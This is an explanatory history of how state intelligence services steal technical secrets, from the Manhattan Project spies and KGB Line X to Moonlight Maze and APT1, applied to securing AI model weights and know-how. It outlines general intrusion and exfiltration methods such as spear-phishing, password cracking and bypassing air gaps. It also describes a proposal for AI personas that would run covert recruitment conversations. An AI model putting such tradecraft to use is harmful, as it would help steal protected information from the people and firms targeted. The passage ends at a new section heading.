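# How state intelligence services steal technical secrets: remote hacking, physical access and human sources

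## The four routes to a secret, and what an air gap cuts

Technical espionage is the theft of protected scientific or engineering information on behalf of a state. Intelligence services have stolen weapon designs, manufacturing methods and source code, and the models that artificial intelligence (AI) companies train are now targets too. A service has four broad ways to get such material. It can break into a computer over a network, put a person or a device near the equipment, recruit somebody who already has access, or tamper with goods on their way to the target.

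AI companies train their models on clusters, which are halls full of specialised chips that work together as one machine. A company could in principle run a cluster with no link to the outside, which ought to close the network route. Which of a leading service's ways in would remain depends on what the service wants and on how a theft proceeds from one step to the next.

A few intelligence services appear often in the public record. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service and works largely through provincial bureaus. The American National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the main American service for recruiting human sources abroad. The GRU is Russia's military intelligence service, and the KGB was the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service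 until 1991.

### The routes

Remote intrusion means breaking into a computer or network over a connection, with nobody near the target. For example, an officer in one country emails a malicious attachment to an engineer in another. When the engineer opens it, it installs an implant, which is hidden software (in other cases hardware) that gives the service lasting access to the device. The intelligence historian Warner, in *Intelligence in Cyber—and Cyber in Intelligence*, compares an implant to a planted spy. Either can collect secrets for years, and a defender who searches and finds nothing cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or he looked in the wrong place. According to Warner, computers mainly changed the scale of spying. A service can now spy on anyone with a network connection from almost anywhere.

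Close access is collection that needs a person or device physically near the target. An older example is a microphone in the wall of a meeting room. A newer one is equipment in the boot of a car outside an office that attacks the building's Wi-Fi. The Wi-Fi attack counts as close access because the equipment has to be near the building, even though somebody at a keyboard does the work, as in remote intrusion.

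A human source is a person with access to secrets who passes them to an intelligence service, such as an engineer who photographs drawings and hands over the pictures. Case officers recruit and run these sources. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, divides the job in *Espionage in Our AI Future* into spotting a candidate, assessing him, developing the relationship, recruiting him and handling him. He lists the classic motives for becoming a source as money, ideology, compromise and ego.

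"Insider" is a wider term than "human source" and covers anyone who misuses legitimate access, whether or not a service recruited them. An employee who copies files to impress his next employer is an insider, but he becomes a human source only if he starts passing them to a service. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for internet engineers, likewise defines an inside attack as one by someone who is authorised to use the system but uses it in a way its owner has not approved.

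Supply-chain interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to a target, altering it and sending it on. The Intercept, working from documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked, describes NSA staff who opened diverted packages and hid beacons in them that communicated with NSA computers. The customer then installs the implant himself. Security writers often use "supply chain" more loosely to include a break-in at a software company whose updates the target will later download, which is remote intrusion aimed at a supplier.

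### What there is to steal

Documents are the simplest kind of secret, because whoever copies a test report or a procurement plan has everything in it. A design, such as an engine drawing or a chip layout, can be copied just as completely, but the thief still has to manufacture the engine or chip.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model itself, unlike someone who copies a design. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, point out that a thief with the weight file can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without further research. The thief does need computers to run it on. One advantage for the defender is that a company can keep the weights in one place, on servers it guards.

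Know-how is harder to define. In AI, it is called algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that developers use to build models, held in code, documents and people's heads. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people have from experience and no document captures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that insights vary greatly in size, from a tuning trick that a researcher can explain in a few sentences to a training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code. They see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism, the central part of the transformer design used in modern language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

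Their example of an insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival who had learned the method before its publication could have used it to improve every language model he trained from then on. But the method alone would not have given him a model to deploy, and he would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train one. A thief without those can do little with a stolen method except sell it to somebody better equipped.

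The kinds of secret overlap in practice. A training recipe can exist in code, in an internal write-up and in the memories of the people who devised it, so a service can hack into the system that holds it, photograph the document or persuade someone to describe it. A service that steals a model's weights can also infer some of the techniques used to produce them.

### The steps of a theft

A theft takes four steps, whichever route the service uses. The service has to find the target, which means learning which machine holds the files and who can open them. It then has to gain access, get the material off the premises or out of the network (security specialists call this exfiltration), and use what it took.

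An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), lists 38 methods of attack and ranks attackers on a five-level scale from OC1 to OC5. It concentrates on how attackers reach the weights, gain access to them and exfiltrate them. That scope makes sense for a defender, who has already lost once the weights are stolen. But for an intelligence service, the operation is only worthwhile if it can use what it steals, and this fourth step can be the hardest when the secret is know-how.

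A service can switch routes from one step to the next. Suppose it wants a sonar manufacturer's design files. It hacks the firm's insurer from abroad and learns which engineers are in debt. A case officer befriends one of them at a trade fair and pays him to plug a USB stick into his office workstation. Malware on the stick copies the files and sends them out over the firm's internet connection. Two years later, the service's laboratory still cannot get its copy of the sonar to work, so the case officer goes back to the engineer to ask what is missing from the drawings.

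The case combined recruitment and hacking. In Shirey's terms, the engineer made an inside attack and the break-in at the insurer was an outside one. A newspaper might well report the whole affair as hacking, because the investigators found malware. Intelligence services organise themselves for such mixtures. According to documents that The Intercept published, the NSA has its own field staff who carry out close access, run human sources, and take part in operations of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

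### What an air gap is, and which steps it touches

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, but data can still cross it. Under Shirey's definition, nothing physically connects the two systems, and people move any data between them by hand, under human control. His example is two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk from one to the other.

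Shirey's wording does not mention radio, but later definitions address wireless links. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* excludes them along with cables. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the companies that issue the web's security certificates, discussed a version that added the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a reply in that discussion, went further and said nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physical manipulation. That standard is demanding because electronic equipment leaks signals as it runs, and a receiver close enough can pick them up without touching anything.

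Shirey's definition of an air gap allows for a USB stick that somebody carries in. A writer in Communications of the ACM calls air gaps a myth in industrial control systems because every such system has some pathway to the outside, if only a stick like that. The disagreement is largely about what the term means. The practical warning is sounder: malware can travel on whatever people carry, and owners who trust in isolation may stop looking for it. The owner of a training cluster would have a good deal to carry, since data, code and software updates have to go in, and the finished weights have to come out if the company means to sell access to the model from computers elsewhere.

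If the sonar files are on an air-gapped machine, the service has somewhat more trouble finding its target, because it can no longer probe that machine from abroad. But the insurer's records are as accessible as before, and the engineer is still in debt. The air gap has a greater effect on access. No email reaches the machine, so somebody or something has to cross the gap, whether that is the engineer with his stick, a device that an officer plants nearby or a component that the service altered before delivery. If the engineer brings in the malware, it copies the files as before but can't send them out over a network. Either he must carry them out too, which gives the guards a second chance to catch him, or the service needs a hidden transmitter and a receiver within range. The air gap doesn't change the last step, the trouble in the laboratory.

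How much an air gap hinders a thief depends on what he is stealing. The weights of a leading model fill a very large file, and a fragment of it is probably of little use. But if a technique takes only three sentences to explain, an engineer can remember it without copying any files.

Mulligan suggests that information on air-gapped systems may be among the things only human sources can obtain. He is arguing for the continued importance of his old profession, and "only" seems too strong, since a planted device or an altered shipment can also cross an air gap. But both methods require someone to handle an object in the right place at the right time, so an officer working only from a desk cannot carry them out alone.

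### One system in a larger organisation

An air gap isolates a system, but an AI company has many systems and many people. The cluster may have no outside connection while the researchers who use it answer email, write code on laptops and discuss results in a chat channel. The office network stays online because the company could hardly do business otherwise. Suppliers of chips, cooling and maintenance have networks too, and some will hold drawings of the building or send technicians into it.

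This may not matter much for model weights, provided that no copy ever leaves the cluster, but it matters a great deal for know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that insights are found on developers' hard drives, in documentation and collaboration tools, and in the minds of researchers and executives. An intelligence service that wants the training recipe may therefore not need access to the machine that ran it.

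Approaching the staff does not always require travel either. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes AI software that would adopt realistic personas and keep up hundreds of early recruitment conversations at once, more than any human officer could manage. Case officers would keep the delicate work of judging and steering the people who respond. This is a proposal, not an account of anything a service has done. But disconnecting an AI company's cluster from the internet would not prevent such approaches, because its researchers would still be online themselves.

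A company can try to isolate its people as well as its machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that doing so against the most capable attackers would involve separate facilities shielded against signal leaks, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and who they communicate with. They expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting model weights would, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and documents as well as one set of guarded servers.

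## 1940s to 1991: stealing technology before there were networks to hack

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, isolated its people in much the way that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for AI companies. Its weapons laboratory stood behind guarded gates at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and workers learned only what their own jobs required. Nobody could break into the laboratory's files remotely, because there were no computer networks. The same was true of most targets of Soviet and East German intelligence until the 1980s, so the period is a rough test of how much a service can steal when nothing is online.

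### The atomic spies

About 200,000 people worked on the wartime American, British and Canadian atomic projects, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Only a few hundred knew enough to give away important secrets. The three best-known Soviet sources at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, did not know about each other's spying, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995).

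Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a process for separating out the kind of uranium a bomb needs, and that August he moved to Los Alamos. There he learned of a problem Soviet scientists had not encountered because they had no plutonium to test. Plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, so a bomb that pushes two pieces together too slowly will blow itself apart before most of the material has reacted. The Americans solved this with implosion, using conventional explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Fuchs told the Soviets about the problem and probably also gave them a rather detailed description of the implosion bomb.

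Hall was another physicist and, like Fuchs, a communist who volunteered. He made contact in November 1944 and passed material on implosion that was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped confirm it. Confirmation mattered because Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence and the secret police, was quick to suspect a trap. In October 1941 a source in London had sent Moscow a British report that a uranium bomb was feasible. Moscow did not act on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly, Holloway thinks, because Beria took the report for disinformation.

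Greenglass was an army machinist who worked on moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inwards. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a network of sources, recruited him. Greenglass handed over sketches of the lens moulds and a diagram of the bomb. But he did not understand enough of what he saw, and when a Soviet official asked him for a formula used in the lens design, he couldn't supply it. Harry Gold, the courier who collected from both Greenglass and Fuchs, later offered to visit Greenglass again, but his Soviet superior told him not to bother. The Joint Committee rated Greenglass the least useful of the four spies it knew about, although it said he might have passed on some workshop knowledge that Fuchs lacked.

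The committee also observed that none of the damage came from people who had broken into a site. It concluded that vetting staff matters more than physical barriers, which is a fair reading of these cases.

Most estimates of the time the spies saved the Soviet Union fall between one and two years. OSTI gives at least 12 to 18 months. The Joint Committee gave a minimum of 18 months, though it wrote before Hall's role became public. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view more loosely, as months or even years. All of these are guesses about what would have happened without the spying. The committee, for example, reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if it had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945.

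Espionage is estimated to have saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, even though its first bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The design was only one of the obstacles. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find its uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them in mining and prospecting. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide that a Soviet team found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That is close to the lower estimates of the time saved by all the espionage.

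Manufacturing caused further delays. The Soviets had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year. Fuchs had given them extensive data on gaseous diffusion, which the Joint Committee believed let them avoid many of the Americans' false leads, but they still produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Stolen ideas also did not always lead to the best design. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which the Soviets showed to one group of physicists but not another. The second group, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with the design that the Soviets tested first, in 1953. Holloway argues that the Soviet Union had strong physicists before the war, who could use the intelligence and could have built a bomb more slowly without it.

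### Shopping lists and Line X

The atomic spies were mostly volunteers who happened to work where the secrets were. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union had a permanent organisation for acquiring Western technology. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) describes this organisation, drawing on KGB documents that Weiss read. He took part in the American response, working on technology transfer for the White House.

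In 1970 the Soviet authorities set up Directorate T, a KGB department for science and technology. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. Two state bodies, one for science and one for military industry, told the intelligence services what to collect. The KGB and the GRU did most of the collecting, with help from the East European services.

Some technical secrets could be collected with little covert work. When relations with the United States improved in the early 1970s, Soviet delegations began to tour American firms and laboratories. In one agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures from the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American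 computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

Line X also tried to buy an embargoed computer through a dummy company, but American officials intercepted the container and put sandbags in it. The Soviets already did some collection remotely. In 1972 they listened in on grain dealers' telephone calls while buying a quarter of the American grain harvest.

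Western governments learned the scale of the system from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the material that Directorate T received. He volunteered to French intelligence, which codenamed him Farewell, and he photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents. France told the United States about him in 1981. Weiss attributes his motive to ideology. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) adds that a French contact had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris, so personal obligation may also have played a part.

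The documents named more than 200 Line X officers at 10 KGB stations in the West and gave more than 100 leads to their recruits. According to Weiss, Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection requirements, with large hauls in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

That success rate counts the technology delivered, and the Soviet economy often failed to make good use of it. Weiss says that Soviet managers had trouble turning laboratory results into products and that quality control was poor. He cites Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote that the country trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), Soviet acquisitions often ended in technical dead ends. Chinese aircraft makers later had similar trouble with tacit knowledge.

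A list of the technology a service wants is also a liability if the other side obtains it. Weiss says that in January 1982 he proposed feeding Line X goods that would look genuine and fail later. In his account, faulty computer chips then reached Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. He calls the operation a great success, but the idea was his own, and his claim should be confirmed from the Soviet side before anyone relies on it. The risk is plausible even without that confirmation, because a buyer who has to hide his identity can't easily complain to the manufacturer.

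### What stolen technology was worth to East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's security and intelligence service, stole technology from West Germany in a similar way. Researchers can now study its archives and have used them in an unusually direct attempt to measure the economic effect of espionage.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, linked records of the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989 to the gap in total factor productivity between East and West Germany in each industry. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when methods and technology improve. If the spying helped, the gap should have narrowed more in industries that received more useful reports. The American Economic Association (2020) reproduced one of the paper's charts,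 which compares East German computer production with the inflow of reports on the matching West German industry.

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and it was larger in industries where East Germany was already closer to the West German level. Both findings fit the Soviet atomic case, where Fuchs mattered far more than Greenglass and the physicists who received his reports could understand them.

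Cause and effect are hard to establish in such a study. The Stasi may have sent its informants after technologies in which East Germany was already investing heavily, and those industries might have caught up somewhat without stolen technology. Glitz and Meyersson's result held up when they checked it against several other measures of technology transfer, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

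The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* estimated that the productivity gap would have been 9.5 percent larger without espionage. The published figure implies a bigger effect, though the two don't measure quite the same thing. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, cited another version for a return of more than 500 to one on a programme that cost €11 million. That cost seems too low to include all the officers and analysts behind two decades of spying, so the ratio probably overstates the Stasi's return.

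Even a real gain of this size left East Germany far behind West Germany. According to ITIF, West German productivity was 3.6 times the East German level at the end of the Cold War. The 13.3 percent estimate suggests that it would have been a little over four times as high without the espionage. Stealing technology may also have done East Germany less visible harm because, as The Diplomat points out, it competes with doing research at home.

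### Project GUNMAN

Vetrov, Fuchs and the Stasi's informants all had legitimate access to what they passed on. Soviet intelligence also read documents typed in the US embassy in Moscow by bugging the typewriters, without, as far as anyone knows, recruiting an American. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes Project GUNMAN, the agency's operation to find the bugs.

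American investigators found implants in 16 IBM Selectric electric typewriters, 13 at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The typewriters were air-gapped, in today's terms, meaning they were not connected to any network. The first was shipped to Moscow in October 1976. Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the implants while the typewriters were in Soviet customs, and a skilled technician would have needed about half an hour for each. The NSA later used this method, known as supply-chain interdiction, on a larger scale.

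A Selectric prints with a small ball that has all the characters on its surface, and metal arms tilt and turn the ball to the right one. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with versions with a strong magnet in the tip. They hid sensors and a transmitter inside a metal bar that ran along the machine. Each character moved the arms in its own pattern, the sensors picked up the magnetic changes, and the electronics turned them into a four-bit code. Once the implant had stored eight characters, it sent them in a short radio burst to a nearby listening post.

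The listeners got an imperfect copy. Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the letters in the alphabet, and NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets probably used the laws of probability to recover the text. The implant also missed spaces and hyphens, because typing them did not move the ball.

The bugging lasted about eight years, although some of the machines arrived only in January 1984. American inspectors searched the embassy, but their equipment often dated from the 1950s and could not catch such short bursts. The Soviets broadcast in the same frequency band as their television stations, and they could switch the implants off remotely when inspectors were present. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney but never worked out its purpose. That year a technician also examined typewriters, but he x-rayed only the parts connected with electrical power. He found nothing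 because the implants in use at the time ran on batteries.

The breakthrough came after an ally found a different Soviet bug in its own embassy. NSA analysts examined that bug in 1983 and assumed that the Americans would be a target too. President Reagan approved a plan to replace the American embassy's electronic equipment and inspect the old machines in the United States. The ambassador's announcement of a communications upgrade gave the NSA a cover story while it shipped about 10 tons of equipment in and 11 tons out. About 25 people then inspected the old equipment piece by piece. On 23 July 1984 a technician, who later said he had been lucky, noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, x-rayed the whole machine and found the implant.

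How much the Soviets learned is unknown. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not determine who had used the bugged machines or where the machines had been. Embassy typewriters are also used mostly for diplomatic papers, so the case is better evidence of a spying method than of stolen technology. The Soviets did not let their own staff type classified material on electric typewriters.

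The Soviets also had the advantage of working in their own country, where they controlled customs and could put a listening post near the building. A service that wanted to do the same to a laboratory in an adversary's country would have to arrange both without help from the local authorities.

### Couriers, codes and defectors

Many of the limits on these operations had little to do with the target's defences, because a service could not simply place a source where it wanted one. After the war Soviet intelligence offered to pay for Greenglass to study at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, but the university turned him down. Another source, codenamed Fogel, was offered a job at Los Alamos but declined it for family reasons, according to OSTI. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret atomic documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. The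 Soviets wanted to recruit him but never discovered who he was.

Delivery was also slow. Soviet intelligence lost touch with Fuchs in early 1944 and had to find out where he had gone. The hydrogen bomb ideas he passed on in 1948 came from a conference two years earlier. Kurchatov could not share the material freely either, because he had to hide where it came from, and many of his scientists credited him with remarkable intuition.

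Every person and message between the source and Moscow also increased the risk of being caught. American codebreakers later read some of the encrypted messages that Soviet officers in the United States sent home. A memo by AFSA (1950), a forerunner of the NSA, records that the atomic spies appeared in messages from 1944 and that investigators identified Fuchs in August 1949. His confession led the FBI to Gold, Gold led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass implicated the Rosenbergs. Hall was never tried because he admitted nothing and the government did not want to reveal in court that it had broken the code.

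Line X was just as vulnerable to a single betrayal. After NATO countries received Vetrov's documents, they expelled or compromised about 200 Soviet officers and sources, and Weiss says Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

We know this history mainly because of the same failures, so it leans towards operations that somebody betrayed or uncovered. Several codenames in the decrypted atomic messages remain unidentified. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, another source inside the project, stayed hidden for 70 years.

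## 1986 to 2013: remote theft becomes routine

The KGB had spent decades acquiring Western technology through recruits and dummy companies, and it was also an early buyer of files stolen over a network. The first well-documented case began with a 75-cent error in the accounts of a shared computer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* (1989). Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who worked there, investigated the error in August 1986 and found that somebody had broken into the computer.

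### The German hackers

The laboratory let the intruder keep connecting while its staff attached printers to the incoming lines and recorded everything he typed. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) reports that over the next ten months he tried to enter about 450 computers, most of them at military sites and defence contractors, and got into more than 30.

His methods were simple. He tried common account names and default passwords, which worked on about 5 percent of the machines. Once inside, he searched for words such as "nuclear" and "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile defence programme) and for passwords that people had left in their files and emails. He also downloaded lists of encrypted passwords, then encrypted dictionary words on his own computer until some of them matched. On one machine he created an account and left it alone for six months before using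 it.

The connections led back to West Germany, but the intruder never stayed online long enough for engineers to trace the call to one telephone. Stoll and his colleagues therefore wrote fake memos about missile defence research and left them for him to find. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the engineers time to complete the trace. A few months later, somebody in the United States wrote to a fictitious secretary named in the memos to ask for more documents, so the intruder had evidently passed the material on.

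In March 1989, West German authorities arrested three men who they said had broken into at least 40 systems for the KGB. According to an account at the time in the hacker magazine Phrack, the men earned several hundred thousand marks, plus drugs, over about three years.

The KGB probably did not get good value. Stoll told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the hackers had obtained sensitive data but nothing classified. His own article describes little non-public material apart from summaries of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. Regulations barred classified computers from the military network the intruder used. Stoll thought some secrets might have ended up on connected machines anyway, but the separation seems to have protected most of what the KGB would have wanted.

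### From Moonlight Maze to APT1

Moonlight Maze was the American name for a much larger campaign in the 1990s against the Pentagon, NASA, the Department of Energy and several universities. The earliest dated record of the case in one National Security Archive collection is a US Navy incident report from October 1996. Officials only began to notice a pattern in 1998, according to Threatpost's *Moonlight Maze*.

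The intruders hid their location by working through a series of hacked servers. One was in Britain, where the administrator cooperated with the police and the FBI and recorded the intruders' activity for about six months. Researchers from the security company Kaspersky and King's College London later found the machine under his desk, still working. Their paper on Securelist, *Penquin’s Moonlit Maze*, describes people who logged in to each victim's computer by hand and ran scripts that told it what to collect and where to send it. Much of the software was freely available, and the intruders improved it by trial and error. They also planted programs that recorded activity on machines they were using themselves, so they stole logs of their own work.

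Investigators said a printout of everything taken would stand three times as tall as the Washington Monument, or about 500 metres, which is roughly five million sheets of paper. If most of it was plain text, the files would total perhaps 10 or 15 gigabytes. According to a news report reposted by Information Security News, Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's infrastructure protection centre, told a Senate subcommittee in October 1999 that the intruders had taken unclassified but sensitive defence research. Intelligence sources quoted in Newsweek's *'We're In The Middle Of A Cyerwar'* thought some of the stolen material might be classified.

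Titan Rain was the American name for a series of intrusions that began around 2003 and that investigators traced to China. The targets included military bases, defence contractors and NASA. The intruders scanned large numbers of computers for known weaknesses, copied files from those they could enter, and left quickly. No firm public figure exists for how much they took, and the Chinese government's role was never settled publicly.

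Private companies were the main victims of Operation Aurora. In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected an attack from China the previous month. It said the intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property and had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, but it did not say how much they had copied. The intruders exploited a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about or had not fixed, in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. An employee could infect his computer just by opening a malicious web page. The intruders also tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists.

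*APT1* (2013), by Mandiant, an American company that investigates computer break-ins, is the fullest public account of a campaign from this period. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. Mandiant traced the group it calls APT1 to networks in Shanghai. It concluded that the group was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, which had its offices in the same district as those networks and recruited English speakers trained in network operations. Mandiant conceded that another secret organisation with the same resources might have been doing the same work nearby, but considered this unlikely. It attributes Aurora to a different Chinese group.

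From 2006, APT1 broke into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries, 115 of them in the United States. Where Mandiant could establish the dates, the group kept its access for an average of 356 days, and in one case for four years and ten months. It took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, price lists and executives' emails. The largest theft Mandiant observed was 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, several hundred times the rough estimate above for the whole of Moonlight Maze. This is partly because companies kept much more material on computers by then.

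### How an operation ran

A typical operation of the 2000s began with an email that appeared to come from a colleague or an executive and had a malicious file attached or linked. In April 2012 APT1 sent Mandiant's staff such an email in the name of the company's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, but nobody clicked on it. In another case, the recipient replied that he wasn't sure the message was genuine, and within 20 minutes somebody wrote back to say that it was.

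If the recipient opened the file, it installed an implant that connected to the intruders' server to fetch instructions. The implant started the connection because firewalls, which filter traffic between a company's network and the internet, were better at blocking connections started from outside the network than from inside it.

The intruders now controlled one computer, which often held nothing of interest. They copied the scrambled passwords stored on it and either worked out the originals or used the scrambled versions directly to log in to other machines. They also listed the other computers on the network and the accounts with administrator rights. They could then move around the network using valid passwords and the same tools the company's technicians used, which made them hard to distinguish from staff.

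The intruders then made sure they could come back. APT1 usually put different implants on several machines, so that finding one would not end the operation. It also used stolen passwords to log in through the company's own system for remote workers, if that system required only a password.

Finally, the intruders packed the files they wanted into compressed, password-protected archives, split the large ones into pieces and sent them out over the internet. Many later returned to steal more. Mandiant watched one intruder return once a week for four weeks, each time taking only the previous week's email.

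Apart from the deceptive email, most of these methods were already in use in 1986, when Stoll's hacker collected passwords, used one machine to reach the next and left himself ways back in. But the targets now held much more information. Warner points out that earlier communications devices transmitted information without storing it, whereas computers do both. The bugged typewriters in Moscow gave Soviet intelligence only what somebody typed while the implants were working, but an intruder in a company's network could copy documents written years before he arrived.

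### Why the services took to it

Stoll wrote in 1988 that espionage over networks could be cheap, nearly immediate and aimed at specific places, and that it seemed to carry little risk of an embarrassing international incident.

Remote theft costs little per victim, but Unit 61398 itself must have been expensive. It had a 12-storey headquarters and, by Mandiant's rough estimate from the size of its buildings, hundreds or even thousands of staff. Mandiant also found signs that programmers had been producing new versions of one family of implants for more than six years, and it estimated that the group was using over 1,000 servers. Once a service has paid for all this, attacking one more company takes little more than another email and some of an operator's time. A case officer recruiting human sources has to spend months on each candidate, and most of that work is of no use for the next one.

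Remote hacking also let intelligence services attack many targets at once. In January 2011 APT1 broke into at least 17 new organisations in 10 industries, probably while still stealing from earlier victims. A service that can do this does not need to know in advance which firm has the best material.

The third attraction was safety. When a country catches a spy, Warner notes, the source usually stands trial and the case officers have to leave. The Soviet Union had lost about 200 officers and sources in this way because of Vetrov's documents. Moonlight Maze's operators faced nothing comparable, and when the first press reports appeared in March 1999 they stopped using the British server. The West German authorities did arrest the three hackers, but could not reach their KGB customers. Exposure could still disrupt an operation. Mandiant published more than 3,000 technical details to help companies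 detect APT1 and expected this to force the unit to change its methods, though the unit could build new tools in the same offices.

Finally, a government could easily deny involvement. The evidence on Moonlight Maze pointed to Russia. Chalmers, a technology journalist, reported that the attacks seemed to come from the Russian Academy of Sciences and took place only during Moscow business hours. But a Russian official quoted in OODA Loop's *National Infrastructure Protection Week?* asked whether anyone thought his country's services were stupid enough to do such a thing directly from Moscow. American investigators suspected Russia but needed its help to identify the intruders. According to an internal FBI memo (1999), a team of six flew there that April to ask for it.

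China also denied the accusations against it, and its Foreign Ministry called Mandiant's findings "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US security firm accuses Chinese military unit of cyber espionage*. In 2010 Mandiant had written that nobody could determine how far the Chinese government was involved in such attacks, and it changed its mind only after three more years of investigations.

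### Had hacking become the main route?

By the early 2010s, many American officials described hacking as the main threat to the country's technology. In October 2011 Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on cyber threats that Chinese economic espionage had reached an "intolerable level" and amounted to a massive trade war. In 2012 General Keith Alexander, the head of the NSA, called the theft of industrial information and intellectual property through cyber espionage the "greatest transfer of wealth in history". Later disclosures about stolen data on the F-35 and C-17 aircraft seemed to support these claims.

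The amount of stolen data was large, but showing that hacking had overtaken the other routes would require comparing it with what human sources took in the same years, and companies like Mandiant saw only the computer break-ins. *Intelligence in the Cyber Era* (Gioe, Goodman and Stevens, 2020) argues that there was a revolution in technology but not in intelligence. A revolution in intelligence, in its view, would quickly alter the nature of the work, disrupt the whole system and change which states are good at it. The study mainly covers British and American services and finds that they adapted more slowly than that, much as they had to radio a century earlier. It leaves open how much a service trying to catch up technologically, such as China's, had gained.

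There was also some doubt about what the thieves could do with so much data. APT1's largest known theft took 6.5 terabytes from a single victim, and the group had at least 141 victims. Someone had to find the useful files, translate them and get them to an engineer who could understand them. Mandiant inferred that APT1's operators must have had support from linguists and industry experts, as well as people who passed the material to whoever had requested it. But it had no direct evidence of who received the files or what the recipients did to process them.

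Mandiant's best example of a useful theft involved very little technology. In 2008 APT1 broke into a wholesale business, and over the next two and a half years it repeatedly read the emails of the chief executive and other senior staff. Press reports say that China negotiated a double-digit percentage cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities during that time. Mandiant accepts that this may have been a coincidence. Even if the emails did help, a negotiator can use the other side's bargaining position as soon as it is translated, whereas a stolen manufacturing process is of little use without a factory that can run it.

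Mandiant argued that the group was unlikely to have kept up such a broad campaign if nobody was benefiting from the results. This is reasonable, but the Soviet record suggests some caution. Line X met most of its collection requirements for years while Soviet industry struggled to turn what it delivered into products. An intelligence service can easily count the files it steals, and it may keep collecting them for a long time before anyone checks what the factories have done with them.

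## 2007 to 2013: how the NSA joined hacking to people and intercepted shipments

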